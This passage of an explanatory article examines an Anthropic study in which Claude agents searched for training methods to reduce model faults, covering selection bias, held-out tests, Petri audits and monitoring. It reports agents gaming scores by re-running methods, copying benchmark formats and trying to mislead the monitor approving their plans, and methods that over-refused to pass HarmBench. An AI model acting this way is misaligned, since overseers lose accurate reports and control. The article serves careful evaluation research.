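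The two deception figures also average different things. The 85% covers the winners of several searches, while the 20% covers all six human ideas, good and bad. Anthropic says that Claude's best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal. If so, the best human proposal closed between 60% and 71% of the gap, which is much closer to Claude's result than the 20% average is. It also used the same main idea as the agents' winning method, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly.

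Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct, and that choosing the best of about 150 noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. They see the study as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine. That reading is reasonable, and the difference in cost supports it, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

In an earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, people could revise their work. The task was to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Two researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the performance that would otherwise be lost by using the weak teacher. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Even when agents beat people in a fairer benchmark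 comparison, the result may not carry over to a real product.

### Held-out benchmarks, Petri and larger models

For each of the ten faults, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on that benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then used the same benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so the chosen method's score on it is subject to selection bias.

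They therefore also tested the chosen methods with Petri, whose scores had not been used to choose them. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had used.

The improvements varied much more in size on Petri than on the benchmarks. On Petri's scale, where 10 is worst and 1 is best, the winning method for deception lowered the score from 7.5 to about 5.7. That is 28% of the way to a perfect score, whereas the same method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The winning method against hidden instructions lowered its score from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way.

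Some of the agents' later progress may not have been real. For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well on Petri as the winner. For hidden instructions, a method from the middle achieved 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, but so would real gains that shrink over time. With only four methods tested for each fault, the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

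In a separate experiment, agents optimised against only one benchmark on hidden instructions. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Testing on new items from the first benchmark would not have revealed this, because the method had learned something specific to that benchmark.

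On jailbreaks, the easiest way to score well was to refuse more. Methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, while acceptable methods closed 29%. The researchers had expected this and rejected such methods automatically. A developer who didn't measure refusals of harmless requests would have chosen one of the rejected methods as the best.

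### Claude Sonnet 5 working on Opus 4.8

The agents in the main study were much more capable than the models they retrained. To test a case closer to future use, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not the training method, and had to work on all ten faults at once.

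In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, and the 65% is the best of dozens of attempts. The trial did not select the released model in this way, so the true difference is probably more than 7 points. To measure it, the researchers would need to run both models through an audit not used in the search. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

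### What the count of cheating may miss

After each run, AI monitors read the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. They found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). None of those attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as a winner.

In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent deliberately exploited the winner's curse by re-running the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If each score had a random error of 2 points, the best of ten runs would look about 3 points better than the method was. In ten cases the agent copied the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some cases fell into more than one group.

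The true number could be higher. The researchers don't report how many planted attempts the monitors would catch, and the monitors came from the same model family as the agents. Even if people read 100 of the transcripts that the monitors had cleared and found no cheating, the monitors could still have missed up to about 47 cases, more than they found.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not. An agent that re-ran a method and gave an innocent reason would already be hard to catch. The count also leaves out inflation that breaks no rules. Trying 150 slightly different methods and keeping the best inflates results in much the same way as re-running one method.

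### Which checks address which problem

| Check | Corrects for luck | Reveals a judge's bias | Used for GEPA | Used for the automated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh items with the same scoring | Yes | No | Yes | For two of the ten faults |
| A different judge or test | Yes, on fresh items | Unless it shares the bias | No | Yes |
| Human review of the results | Yes, on fresh items | Unless people share the bias | No | No |
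| Results in real use | Yes | Usually | No | No |

The last two columns refer to Agrawal and colleagues' original study and to the main study by Chen and colleagues. GEPA had less need for a different judge, because most of its scores came from known answers and software checks. The IFBench test items also contained kinds of instruction absent from training. That makes them a harder test than new items of familiar kinds, and GEPA gained only 1.7 points on them.

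Eight of the ten hidden benchmarks for the automated researchers used a new dataset, subject or type of task. The other two used unseen parts of a benchmark that the agents had already optimised for. Petri provided a different test for all ten, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. People had inspected samples from each benchmark beforehand, but the study reports no human grading of the retrained models' answers. A fault shared by the benchmark judges and Petri's judge could therefore have gone undetected.

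People can look for such a fault by grading answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which, as the student with the interview tool did. If the judge prefers the new version and people don't, the problem is probably the judge. To catch faults that people also tend to miss, such as confident false claims, reviewers need time and the means to check the facts.

Real use can reveal problems that tests didn't cover, but results take longer to arrive, and users may reward flattery. Developers can reduce this risk by also measuring outcomes that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether a customer has to come back with the same problem.

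A held-out test also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a developer checks ten versions on it and releases the best, the test has become another selection set, and the winner's score on it is inflated too. The developer then needs new items to measure how good that version is. An automated loop can go through hundreds of versions in a few days, so it's safest to keep the final test outside the loop and use it once.
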